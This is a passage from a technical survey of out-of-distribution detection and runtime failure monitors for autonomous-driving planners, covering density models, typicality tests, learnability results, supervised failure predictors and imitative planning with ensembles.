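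The researchers also tried adding an explicit class for unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The example outliers therefore need to resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the detector will receive. That seems achievable for lost cargo, but Li and colleagues mention autonomous driving as a field where it is not, because each unfamiliar situation differs from the last.

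Larger networks with broader pre-training are a better solution because they learn more features, so it is more likely that one of them captures what is new. Progress is slow on difficult cases. On ImageNet-OOD, even the largest network, pre-trained on internet-scale data, had an error of over 5% that the oracle could not remove, and the best real detector performed well below the oracle. Some of the gains from pre-training also arose because the test images were no longer entirely new to the networks. Detection of ImageNet-OOD jumped when the pre-training data included the larger collection from which its images came.

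If a network has already learned features for uniforms and traffic cones, that is a flaw in a benchmark, but it helps a vehicle because the network can represent differences that a planner ignores. This is a good reason to run a detector on a foundation model alongside the planner, as Keser and colleagues did. Li and colleagues show that such a detector cannot cover every kind of novelty, but it may still be useful for the kinds that its features capture.

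### Foreign images with high density

A density model trained directly on the inputs can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, even though it has no classes and has to account for the whole image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They reported the results in bits per dimension, the average negative logarithm of the density per colour value in the image, so lower values mean higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.464 and the house numbers scored 2.389, so the model assigned higher density to the house numbers than to the kind of image it was trained on. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits.

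Two other types of density model made the same error, as did a flow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five flows changed almost nothing. The effect works in only one direction, as a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers.

A model can assign higher density to new images than to familiar ones because the new images' pixel values vary less. Suppose a model takes a single number x as input and has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log density is a constant minus x²/2. For familiar data, with variance 1, this averages the constant minus 0.5. For new data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25, it averages the constant minus 0.125, which is higher because the data are closer to the middle of the curve. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10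 but less variation in all three colours, so they "sit inside" the training distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed this by moving pixels towards mid-grey, which raised the density of both kinds of image.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the error as most likely when the out-of-distribution data are simpler than the training data. Fog simplifies a street image by lowering contrast and hiding detail, so a density model of raw street images might rate a foggy road as more familiar than a clear one.

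Most density-based detectors for driving work on latent vectors, where this problem is smaller. But a more accurate density does not always make a better detector there either. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to ImageNet features, then gradually replaced its covariance with one that treats all directions alike. The fit to familiar data got worse with every step, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved.

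### Typicality

One reply is that a detector should not treat the input with the highest density as the most familiar. A bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost no samples fall there because the region around the centre has so little volume. With a standard deviation of 1 in each of d dimensions, nearly all samples lie about √d from the centre, which is about 55 for 3,072 dimensions. An all-grey image at the centre would have the highest density but look nothing like a typical sample.

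Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. It raises an alarm if the density is unusually high as well as if it is unusually low. For a batch of M images, the score is:

| −(1/M) · (log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_M)) − H |

The vertical bars mean absolute value, and H is the average of −log p over the training data. The researchers set the alarm threshold by computing the same score for many batches of familiar images held back from training.

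With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. It did less well when the two sets of images were more alike. With a flow trained on ImageNet, it flagged 20% of CIFAR-10 batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25. On CIFAR-100, which is very similar to CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. A flow trained on celebrity faces gave the faces and CIFAR-10 almost the same densities, so no density threshold could have separated them.

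Needing batches is a disadvantage on the road because the test assumes that the images in a batch are independent. Ten video frames recorded within a second are nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than one.

Li and colleagues also object that whether a point is typical depends on which property one checks. A point in 3,072 dimensions whose coordinates all equal 1 passes the test above, because its distance from the centre is √3072, as expected. But its coordinates average 1, while those of samples from the distribution average within a few hundredths of 0, so by that property it is extremely atypical.

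Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a later detector that requires more than high density to accept an input as familiar. It also estimates local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the model's data can vary around a point. If that number is too low, the region holds very little probability despite its high density, and the detector treats the input as unfamiliar.

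### Why a perfect density is not enough

All of these failures could still be faults of imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem remains when the density is exactly right. Density is an amount of probability per unit of something, so it changes with the quantity used to describe the data. If f is a reversible change of description, the new density is:

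p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|

With several dimensions, the determinant from the formula for normalising flows takes the place of f′(x).

Suppose a detector compares two speeds, 5 and 20 metres per second, and has the exact probability density at each. The density is 0.02 per m/s at the lower speed and 0.04 per m/s at the higher one, so the lower speed looks less familiar. Now suppose a developer describes the same recordings by stopping distance instead. At a constant braking rate of 5 m/s², a car travelling at speed v stops in v²/10 metres, and this distance changes with speed at a rate of v/5.

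| Speed | Density by speed | Stopping distance | Rate of change | Density by stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.02 per m/s | 2.5 m | 1 | 0.02 per metre |
| 20 m/s | 0.04 per m/s | 40 m | 4 | 0.01 per metre |

When the same recordings are described by stopping distance instead of speed, the higher speed looks less familiar, even though each description can be calculated from the other. About 4% of the recordings have speeds between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s, but their stopping distances spread over four metres, which is about 1% per metre. The 2% with speeds between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s spread over only one metre, which is 2% per metre.

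Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of description can give every point almost any density, including the same density everywhere. The problem remains even if the data must follow a standard bell curve in the new description, as in a normalising flow. With two or more dimensions, there is always a change of description that swaps the densities of a familiar and an anomalous point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

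In an image that is almost entirely near-black, suppose about one pixel in a thousand is white. The near-black pixels are spread over about a thousand times as many colour values as the white ones, so the two groups have the same density. A density-based detector therefore accepts the white pixels, but flags a few pixels of a particular dark grey that a person would hardly notice.

Such changes of description are common and usually unintentional. Camera settings, image compression and encoder training all affect the measured distance between two scenes. Rescaling the features or mixing them linearly doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, but nonlinear changes, such as replacing speed with stopping distance, do.

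A detector can avoid this problem by dividing a scene's density in familiar driving by its density in a background distribution that represents unfamiliar driving. If the background density is 0.01 per m/s at both speeds in the example, the ratios are 2 and 4. If the scenes are measured by stopping distance instead of speed, the background densities become 0.01 and 0.0025 per metre, but the ratios are still 2 and 4. However, the developer has to state how unfamiliar scenes are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh regard this as an improvement, because a detector based on density alone relies on an unstated assumption of the same kind.

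An example from Li and colleagues shows how much the assumption matters. Familiar values follow a bell curve centered at 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centered at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring values by the exact density of the familiar data makes −2 and 2 equally suspicious and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Scoring higher values as more suspicious gives about 0.92, but choosing this rule requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar data lie.

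### What detection has to assume

Learning theorists have asked whether any detector could work without such knowledge. Fang (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, gave conditions under which detection is possible, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended them. In this theory, detection is learnable if there is one training method that uses only familiar data and gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error as the data grow. It has to do so for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that the developer considers possible. Leaving aside errors in classifying familiar inputs, the error is:

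R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

R_in is the share of familiar scenes that the detector flags, R_out is the share of unfamiliar scenes that it accepts, and α is the unknown proportion of unfamiliar scenes on the road. Fang and colleagues show that, because α is unknown, a single detector must bring R_in and R_out to their separate minimums at the same time. Both minimums are zero, since a detector that never raises an alarm has an R_in of zero and one that always does has an R_out of zero. The single detector would therefore have to make no errors of either kind. This is impossible if some scenes occur in both the familiar and unfamiliar distributions, such as a quiet street with parked cars that could be in Boston or Munich.

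A detector can still confuse new scenes with familiar ones even when the two distributions don't overlap. Suppose the recordings include no street markets. Markets may be part of familiar driving and missing by chance, or they may belong to the unfamiliar distribution. The recordings are identical in both cases, so the detector treats markets the same way in both and is wrong in one of them. More recordings would settle this for markets, but they would always miss other scenes.

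*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) works out which further assumptions make detection possible. It distinguishes two kinds of success. In the stronger kind, a developer can calculate in advance how much data will be enough. In the weaker kind, some finite amount is enough, but the developer can't calculate it in advance because it depends on the unknown distributions.

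| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Unfamiliar scenes lie at least a fixed distance from familiar ones | Yes, with a known amount of data if familiar scenes fill a region of limited size |
| The familiar or the unfamiliar density changes smoothly | Yes, with the same condition for a known amount of data |
| The familiar region has no holes or dents (it is convex) | No, with two or more dimensions |
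| The familiar region is convex, and familiar scenes have a density | Yes, but with no known amount of data |

With a fixed minimum distance, the detector accepts a scene if it lies within that distance of a training scene and flags everything else. This is nearest-neighbour detection, which developers already use, so the theory supports an existing method. However, it may need an enormous amount of data. If a scene has ten features and each ranges over ten times the minimum distance, dividing each range into steps of that distance gives ten billion cells for the training data to fill.

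Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the familiar and unfamiliar data there are well separated. Whether road scenes are also well separated depends on the representation. In the earlier experiment, the network's features did not separate dogs from cats. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that complete separation is realistic for images, since even the slightest random noise in the pixels can make two distributions overlap.

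Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work in every situation. A developer can still build a detector for a stated kind of novelty, such as lost cargo or fog, and test whether the representation separates scenes containing it from familiar ones. The result would not apply to kinds of novelty the developer has not thought of.

### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker can try to alter the input so that an unfamiliar scene scores as familiar and the planner carries on, or so that a familiar scene scores as unfamiliar and the vehicle slows or stops for no reason. Both are possible because a detector usually is, or relies on, a neural network, and small changes to an image can move its latent vector a long way. A detector that shares the planner's encoder may be especially vulnerable, because one alteration can affect both. Le Lan and Dinh warn that their construction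 can also be used maliciously. Someone who controls how the inputs are represented could choose which ones a density-based detector flags without changing the density model.

Certified defences offer limited protection against such changes. They provide a mathematical proof that no alteration up to a stated size, such as changing each pixel's brightness by at most 1%, can reverse the detector's decision on a given input. Suppose the alarm threshold is 10 and alterations of this size are proven to change a scene's score by at most 3. A scene that scores 14 will then stay at 11 or above, so the alarm is certain. If the scene scores 12, the proof does not rule out a drop to 9, which would not trigger the alarm.

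The guarantee covers only the stated kind and size of alteration. It does not cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by far more than 1%. It also does not show that the original decision was correct. If a detector accepts a police officer giving hand signals as an ordinary pedestrian, the guarantee means only that the detector will still do so after a slight change to the image.

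## Whether unfamiliar scenes are the ones where planners fail

Detecting an unfamiliar scene helps only if the planner is likely to drive badly in it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should judge a runtime check by the wrong outputs it discards, not by the novelty it detects. In their experiments, comparing how well detectors spotted novelty did not show which one caught errors best. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts their term "model scope" for the inputs on which a model is accurate enough. A planner's scope can therefore include some unfamiliar scenes and exclude some familiar ones.

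On average, planners drive worse in new places, as Diffusion Planner did in Munich. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which adds recovery mechanisms to existing planners, reports smaller gaps. Without these mechanisms, three planners scored 3.5 to 9.7 points lower on new routes than on familiar ones.

The recovery mechanisms also helped on familiar routes. They raised the score of UniAD, the planner with the smallest gap, by 25.2 points on new routes and 20.9 on familiar ones. UniAD therefore had many avoidable failures on familiar routes, where a novelty detector should not raise an alarm. BridgeDrive already drove well on familiar routes and gained only 0.1 points there, compared with 3.8 on new ones. Novelty may predict failure better as planners improve on familiar roads, but three planners are too few to establish a trend.

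### A test of novelty against failure

Average scores can't show whether a novelty score picks out the individual scenes in which a planner fails. Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested this in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (September 2026). They ran the planner VAD on 5,119 nuScenes frames. VAD converts camera images into bird's-eye-view features, which describe the surroundings as seen from above, and then into a three-second plan. They counted a frame as a failure if the plan's ADE was over 2 metres or if the plan led to a collision that the human driver's path avoided. By this definition, VAD failed in 1,606 frames (31.37%).

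The team computed the novelty scores by fitting Gaussian mixtures to features from the training frames. For comparison, they trained small networks on examples of VAD's successes and failures to predict when it would fail. One network used the planning representation, the 512 numbers from which VAD computes its plan. Others used only information available outside VAD: the ego vehicle's state, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the finished plan.

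| Input | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Front-camera features | Novelty score | 0.500 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Novelty score | 0.526 |
| Vehicle state and command | Trained on failures | 0.753 |
| Plan and command | Trained on failures | 0.815 |
| Planning representation | Trained on failures | 0.844 |
| Vehicle state, command and plan | Trained on failures | 0.900 |
| All of these plus the planning representation | Trained on failures | 0.890 |

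The novelty scores predicted failures about as well as guessing. The best predictor needed no access to VAD's internals, and adding the planning representation did not improve it. Discarding the 20% of frames that this predictor rated riskiest lowered the failure rate from 31.4% to 17.1%. A perfect ranking would have lowered it to about 14%.

The jump from 0.526 to 0.844 reflects a change of features as well as the switch from novelty scores to a supervised predictor. The team averaged the image and bird's-eye-view features over the whole scene, which can hide a small unusual object. They did not fit a density to the planning representation, so we can conclude little from the result about detectors such as REDOUBT, which works on the planner's own latent vectors.

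### What the successful predictors had learned

Much of the supervised predictors' success came from distinguishing turns from straight driving. In one test, a plan failed if its direction in the final second differed from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. The driving command alone predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.795, because they are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among strongly curved paths, every predictor performed close to chance.

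For example, suppose a planner fails in 50 of 100 turns and in 10 of 100 straight stretches. A predictor that rates every turn as risky and every straight stretch as safe has an AUROC of about 0.74. But it cannot distinguish the turns where the planner fails from those where it succeeds, so it is of little use when the vehicle has to turn left.

A high ADE can also reflect either an error of direction or a difference in speed. After three seconds, 79.2% of VAD's plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver, while 31.5% were more than a metre to one side. Many plans counted as failures may therefore be sensible but faster or slower than the human's.

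Advani and colleagues also tried two physical definitions of failure. In 15.3% of frames, the plan touched the road boundary where the human driver's path did not. The predictor using state, command and plan reached an AUROC of 0.818 for these failures. In 12.8% of frames, the plan passed within a metre of another road user. These failures, the kind most likely to hurt someone, were among the hardest to predict, with an AUROC of only about 0.70 whether the predictor used the planning representation or the outside information.

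### Why novelty helped with maps

The same team found a clearer link between novelty and error in LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images. They counted it as a failure when the mapped lanes were on average more than half a metre from the real ones. Novelty of the bird's-eye-view features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.729. Frames the detector flagged had an average error of 66 centimetres, compared with 47 for the others. Supervised predictors again did better, with an AUROC of 0.780 using LaneSegNet's internal features and 0.825 using the lanes it had mapped.

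One plausible reason for the difference is that drawing lanes depends directly on what the cameras show, so an unusual view makes the task harder, whereas a planner can disagree with a human driver at an ordinary junction. But the novelty scores also differed slightly. For LaneSegNet, the team kept a coarse two-by-two layout of the bird's-eye-view features instead of averaging over the whole scene. For LaneSegNet's camera images, the choice of summary changed the AUROC from 0.636 to 0.679.

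The study covers only two networks, tests planning only in open loop, and includes no deliberate distribution shift, such as a new country. If nearly all the test frames are familiar, a novelty detector has little to find, and the failures must have other causes. The results are good evidence that novelty does not explain VAD's everyday failures, but they don't show whether a novelty detector would warn of failures in a new place such as Munich. The gradient score of De Vita and colleagues did warn of collisions, but only in a simple simulator and only a second before impact.

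### Checking the scene and the decision together

Besides the density model that scores the scene, REDOUBT has a module that estimates whether the plan will cause a collision or take the vehicle off the road. Wang and colleagues trained this module without recordings of crashes. They covered the vehicle's outline with circles of radius R and measured the distance d from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle or road edge. If d is smaller than R, the plan receives a penalty of exp(R − d) − 1 for an obstacle or R − d for a road edge. The module learns to predict whether a plan's average penalty exceeds a threshold and how far the plan will be from the human driver's path.

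Combining the two checks gives four cases. In the evaluation, a decision counts as "uncertain" if it led to a driving violation in simulation. The last column shows how many percentage points each case contributed to recall, the share of all unsafe cases that REDOUBT detected.

| Scene | Decision | Classification | Contribution to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Certain | Safe | None |
| Familiar | Uncertain | Unsafe | 1.16 |
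| OOD | Certain | Unsafe | 10.73 |
| OOD | Uncertain | Unsafe | 78.64 |

REDOUBT's total recall is 90.53%, compared with 55.29% and 65.73% for two simpler methods. However, Wang and colleagues count every OOD scene as unsafe, whatever happens in it, and these scenes account for 89.37 of the 90.53 points. The recall therefore mostly shows that REDOUBT flags rare types of scenes. It can't show that such scenes are dangerous, because they count as unsafe by definition.

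REDOUBT's recall also shows little about how well it detects violations in familiar scenes, which a novelty detector alone would miss. These violations made up 10.63% of the unsafe cases, and REDOUBT missed 9.47% of all unsafe cases. It could therefore have caught anywhere from 11% of these violations, if they accounted for every miss, to all of them, if they accounted for none. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a check that raised an alarm in every scene would score 100%.

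The 10.73 points come from OOD scenes in which the planner committed no violation. Guérin and colleagues would count alarms in these scenes as false. Wang and colleagues still consider the scenes hazardous, which is reasonable if the planner was just lucky. Rerunning the scenes with small changes in traffic would help show whether it was lucky.

Separate tests of the plan module are more informative because they use actual violations. When other road users reacted to the ego vehicle, the module's AUROC was 75.7% for at-fault collisions and 79.5% for leaving the road, compared with 65.7% and 67.1% for the planner's own confidence. But to catch 95% of the drives with an at-fault collision, the module would also flag 58% of the drives without one.

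### Predicting the errors that matter

A check meant to catch bad driving can predict it directly. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that many forecasting errors are harmless. Suppose a car in the next lane is forecast to go straight, but it turns. The forecast is equally wrong whichever way the car turns, but turning into the ego vehicle's lane is dangerous, while turning away leaves the road clearer.

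Their detector measures errors by the planner's cost function, which gives higher values to worse situations, such as being close to another vehicle. It works in three steps:

1. Draw many possible movements of another road user from the forecast.
2. Compute the cost of each for a given future moment.
3. When that moment arrives, raise an alarm if the actual cost is higher than nearly all the forecast costs.

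The team proves a limit on false alarms. Suppose an error counts as serious if the actual cost falls in the worst 5% of the forecast distribution. If the detector draws 59 samples and raises an alarm only if the actual cost is at least as high as every sample, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. The proof can't give a strong limit on missed errors with the same settings.

Farid and colleagues tested the cost-based detector on 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving, 3.5% of which they had labelled by hand as containing harmful forecasting errors. Its AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a simpler detector that checked only for movements that were unlikely under the forecast. On recordings of human driving without any collisions, the simpler detector flagged 58.5% of stretches and the cost-based one flagged about 6%.

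The cost-based detector needs no examples of failure, but it needs a cost function that reflects danger. It reacts only once events have begun to depart from the forecast, and it gives no warning if the forecast correctly includes a dangerous movement that the planner handles badly.

### Density compared with supervision

In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) compared novelty detection with supervised error prediction, using the same latent features from a forecasting network for both. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to these features to detect novelty, and separately trained a small network to predict the size of the forecasting network's errors. They used the Shifts dataset, whose training recordings all come from dry weather in Moscow.

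The mixture was better than the supervised network at recognising the new cities and weather in the test data, with an AUROC of 56.8% against 52.3%. The supervised network was much better at finding large errors. To measure this, the team removed scenes step by step, starting with the highest scores, and tracked the average error of the rest. The area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 0.232 for the supervised network and 0.440 for the mixture. Random removal gives 0.536 and a perfect ranking gives 0.190.

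New conditions made the forecasting network's errors only about 20% larger on average, from 1.03 to 1.23 metres. Large errors also occur in complicated but familiar traffic, so even a perfect novelty detector would have missed many of them.

Supervised prediction also works in closed loop. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, recorded three planners on simulated routes and trained a simple predictor on each planner's collisions, traffic-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. The predictor takes as input the planner's internal descriptions of other road users, the ego vehicle and the map. It computes a risk value w·x + b for each description x, with weights w and an offset b learned from past failures, and combines the values so that a few high ones can dominate. It predicted failures within the next two seconds with AUROCs of 0.833 to 0.868. An adapted version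 of the detector by Farid and colleagues reached 0.496 to 0.639, though that detector was designed to find harmful forecasting errors, not every kind of driving failure.

A predictor with access to the planner's internals is not always the best choice. When Liang and colleagues fixed the alarm thresholds in advance, their own predictor caught 43.7% of failures by DriveTransformer, one of the three planners. A simpler method that measured how much the planner's recent plans and controls had changed caught 60.1%.

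Acting on such a prediction can prevent crashes. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a supervised monitor combined with a simple braking rule cut UniAD's collision rate by 62.9% in simulated dangerous situations. A collision rate alone does not show how often the vehicle braked unnecessarily.

### Failures that nobody has recorded

The main objection to supervised predictors is that they learn to associate risk only with features that accompanied failures in their training data. If none of those failures involved a police officer directing traffic, a predictor has no basis for treating an officer as a risk, even if the planner's representation includes one. A density model might react to the unusual features without having been trained on such a failure.

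The available evidence weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. On the shifted part of the data used by Wiederer and colleagues, the supervised network still ranked errors far better than the mixture (0.272 against 0.462), although it was trained only on dry days in Moscow. Liang and colleagues found that their predictors could still detect approaching failures on new routes. But in both cases the failures were probably similar in kind to earlier ones. A car may brake later in snow than forecast, but late braking also occurs on dry roads. Neither test included a situation that required an entirely new response.

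This is a good argument for running both kinds of check, as Wiederer and colleagues do. Their two modules together add only 0.14 milliseconds of computation. A developer should then test the novelty score on deliberate shifts and not expect it to find everyday errors.

### Comparing a model's written reasoning with its plan

Some recent driving models write a short explanation before producing a plan, which allows another check, whether the two agree. If the text describes a stop but the plan keeps the vehicle moving, something is wrong, even if the scene is familiar. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this on 150 pairs of text and plan from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA.

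The explanations first have to be accurate, and human annotators judged a third of them unreliable, usually because they described something that was not there, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Explanations for keeping the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but explanations for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the plan. Seven of those 26 plans were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 plans that matched.

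To automate the comparison, the team gave a language model the explanation and the planned positions and had it score their agreement from 1 to 5. On a bend, positions alone can lead to a wrong score. In one case, the explanation was "nudge left", but the plan ended 6.58 metres to the right of the vehicle's initial heading because the road curved right. The plan moved the vehicle from 0.96 metres right of the lane centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matched the explanation. Adding positions relative to the lane improved the results with all four models tested.

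With the most accurate of these models, the check flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. A novelty detector based on reconstruction error flagged three of the nine unsafe plans in one version and none in another. Nine cases is a very small sample, and Yu and colleagues describe this detector as a simple reference point. On another 15 unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes, the check flagged seven to ten, depending on the language model, while the novelty detector flagged one or two.

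Speed is a problem, since Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second. One language model took 3.75 seconds per comparison and another took about 30. A model that outputs only probabilities took about 0.1 seconds but flagged 38 of the 91 safe plans.

A plan can also match a mistaken explanation. If the explanation describes an officer as a waiting pedestrian and the plan is to drive on, the two agree. Yu and colleagues avoided such cases by having annotators remove the unreliable explanations first, which isn't possible in a moving vehicle. Of the 17 unsafe plans among the original 150 pairs, eight were paired with explanations that the annotators had removed.

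## Scoring a plan by how likely a human driver is to make it

A scene's novelty score is the same for every plan, so it cannot show which plan suits the scene. It can also miss errors that arise later in the system. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) points out that planners act on forecasts of where other road users will go, so a wrong forecast can spoil the plan without being caught by a check on the camera frames. A more direct check estimates how likely a human driver would be to make the planned movement in that scene.

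### Splitting one density into two checks

Let x be the scene and y the plan. Each recorded moment is a pair, consisting of a scene and the movement the driver made in it, so the recordings have a joint density p(x, y). The density of a plan given the scene is, by definition, p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x). Multiplying by p(x) and taking logarithms gives:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

Density-based scene detectors estimate log p(x). The term log p(y | x) measures how common the plan y is among drivers who face the scene x.

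Checking only the sum of log p(x) and log p(y | x) would not show whether the scene or the plan is unusual. Suppose stopping on an open motorway has log p(x) = −2 and log p(y | x) = −9, while merging out of a coned-off lane has log p(x) = −9 and log p(y | x) = −2. Both sums are −11, but the first plan is a mistake on a familiar road and the second is what humans do in a rare scene. A scene description also contains far more numbers than a plan, so variation in log p(x) could be large enough to hide any variation in log p(y | x).

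Although the terms are separate, the plan score depends on the scene being familiar. Where p(x) is zero, p(y | x) is zero divided by zero, so the recordings do not determine it. The same problem appears in training. A network q(y | x) learns by maximising its average log density over the recordings, which is:

∫ p(x) · [ ∫ p(y | x) · log q(y | x) dy ] dx

The training average weights each scene x by its probability density p(x). If a scene has zero density, the network's output for it doesn't affect the average, so two networks that fit the recordings equally well can give opposite scores to the same plan in that scene. Neither network returns an error, because each can score any plan in any scene by extrapolating from its training scenes.

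If the recordings contain no work zones, the network may score plans there as it would on an ordinary road, high for keeping lane and low for merging. Neither score reflects what humans do when they reach the cones. A plan check therefore needs to be paired with a scene check, and if the scene check classifies the work zone as an ordinary road, the plan score will not reveal the error.

### Deep imitative models

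Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, built a planner around an estimate of p(y | x). Their plan is a list of 40 positions on the ground, s₁ to s₄₀, a tenth of a second apart. The network estimates the density one position at a time:

log q(s | x) = log q(s₁ | x) + log q(s₂ | s₁, x) + … + log q(s₄₀ | s₁, …, s₃₉, x)

Each term comes from a bell curve over the next position, centred at:

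2s_{t−1} − s_{t−2} + m_t

The first two parts give the position the vehicle would reach at constant velocity. If it has just moved from 10 to 11 metres, that position is 2 × 11 − 10 = 12 metres. The network uses a laser scan, the vehicle's recent positions and the state of the traffic light to add a correction m_t and set the width of the curve. An earlier version did not have the light as an input, so its p(y | x) averaged over red and green.

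The probability distribution for each step has only one peak, but the distribution over whole plans can have several. At a junction, if the first few positions move slightly to the left, the distributions for all later positions shift left too. Left and right turns can therefore both score well, while a path between them, into the kerb, scores badly. A score based on average distance from a single predicted path cannot rate both turns above the path between them.

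The planner also has to follow a route, so it looks for the plan s that maximises the sum of two terms:

log q(s | x) + log p(G | s)

G is the goal, and log p(G | s) is higher when the plan reaches the goal better. The goal can be a point on the route, a line or a region of the road. The planner starts from a random plan and repeatedly adjusts the positions in the direction that increases the sum.

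Over about 8,000 rounds of planning, the density term averaged about +104 and the goal term −4. A log density can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres peaks at about 4 per metre, and the natural logarithm of that peak is about 1.38. Over 80 coordinates (40 positions with two each), this adds up to about 111. Developers can therefore interpret a score of 104 only by comparing it with other scores from the same model. Like any density, the score also depends on the quantities chosen to describe the plan.

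The density term kept the vehicle on the correct side of the road even when Rhinehart and colleagues placed the route points on the wrong side, in a simulated town without other traffic. In the town where it had trained, the vehicle completed all ten journeys and spent 0.3% of the time in the wrong lane. In a second town, it completed seven of ten. The researchers also added a penalty for potholes, which the demonstrations did not contain. In the training town, the vehicle hit 10 of 230 potholes with the penalty, compared with 177 without it, but its time in the wrong lane rose from 0.06% to 1.5%.

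Rhinehart and colleagues then used the combined score as a check on plans. They set the threshold one standard deviation below the average score of plans that led to where the expert had actually gone. In 1,650 held-out scenes, they planned to three kinds of goal:

| Goal | Plans accepted |
|---|---|
| Where the expert actually went | 89.4% |
| A point 20 metres ahead on the route | 73.8% |
| The same point, moved 2.5 metres off the road | 2.5% |

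The check caught 97.5% of the off-road plans. With equal numbers of off-road plans and plans to the expert's position, 90.2% of its alarms were correct. On a real road, where bad plans are much rarer, that share would be lower. The check also rejected about a quarter of the plans to ordinary points on the route, which is a lot of false alarms for a vehicle that replans several times a second. The test varied the goal but not the scene, so it shows that the density can separate good plans from clearly bad ones, but not how well it does so on unfamiliar roads.

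### Robust imitative planning

Two years later, a team that included the same three researchers addressed the extrapolation problem by replacing the single density model with an ensemble. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) calls the method robust imitative planning (RIP). Each of the K models starts from different parameters and trains on a different random resample of the demonstrations. The models should end up with similar densities where there is plenty of data, but nothing in the training makes them agree where there is none.

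The alarm is the variance of the plan's score across the models:

u(y) = (1/K) · Σₖ (log q_k(y | x) − average)²

In the factorisation, this variance replaces log p(x). It is meant to show whether the data determine the plan score for a scene, but it does not estimate how common the scene is.

The ensemble also changes which plan the vehicle chooses. The worst-case rule gives each plan the lowest of its K scores and picks the plan whose lowest score is best. The averaging rule picks the plan with the best average score. Suppose three models score two plans as follows:

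| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 | −20 | −8 | −20 | 72 |
| B | −5 | −6 | −5.5 | −5.5 | −6 | 0.17 |

A planner that used only the first model would pick A. The worst-case rule picks B because B's lowest score, −6, is higher than A's, −20. The averaging rule also picks B here, but the two rules can disagree. If the third model gave plan A −10 instead of −20, A's average would rise to −4.7 and the averaging rule would pick A, while the worst-case rule would still pick B.

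The rule averages the logarithms of the densities. If it averaged the densities and then took the logarithm, A would score −2.4 and B −5.4, so A would win. A density of e⁻²⁰ is practically zero, but it lowers an ordinary average by only a third. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking the geometric mean of the densities, which a single value near zero lowers sharply.

A check needs both the average score, to catch plans that humans do not make, and the variance, to catch scenes in which the average is unreliable. If all three models gave a plan −20, the variance would be zero, and a check that used only the variance would raise no alarm. This would probably happen if a vehicle planned to stop on an open motorway, because the scene is familiar and every model has enough data to rate the plan as very unlikely. Filos and colleagues use the variance to decide when to ask a human driver for help.

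### Tests on unfamiliar roads

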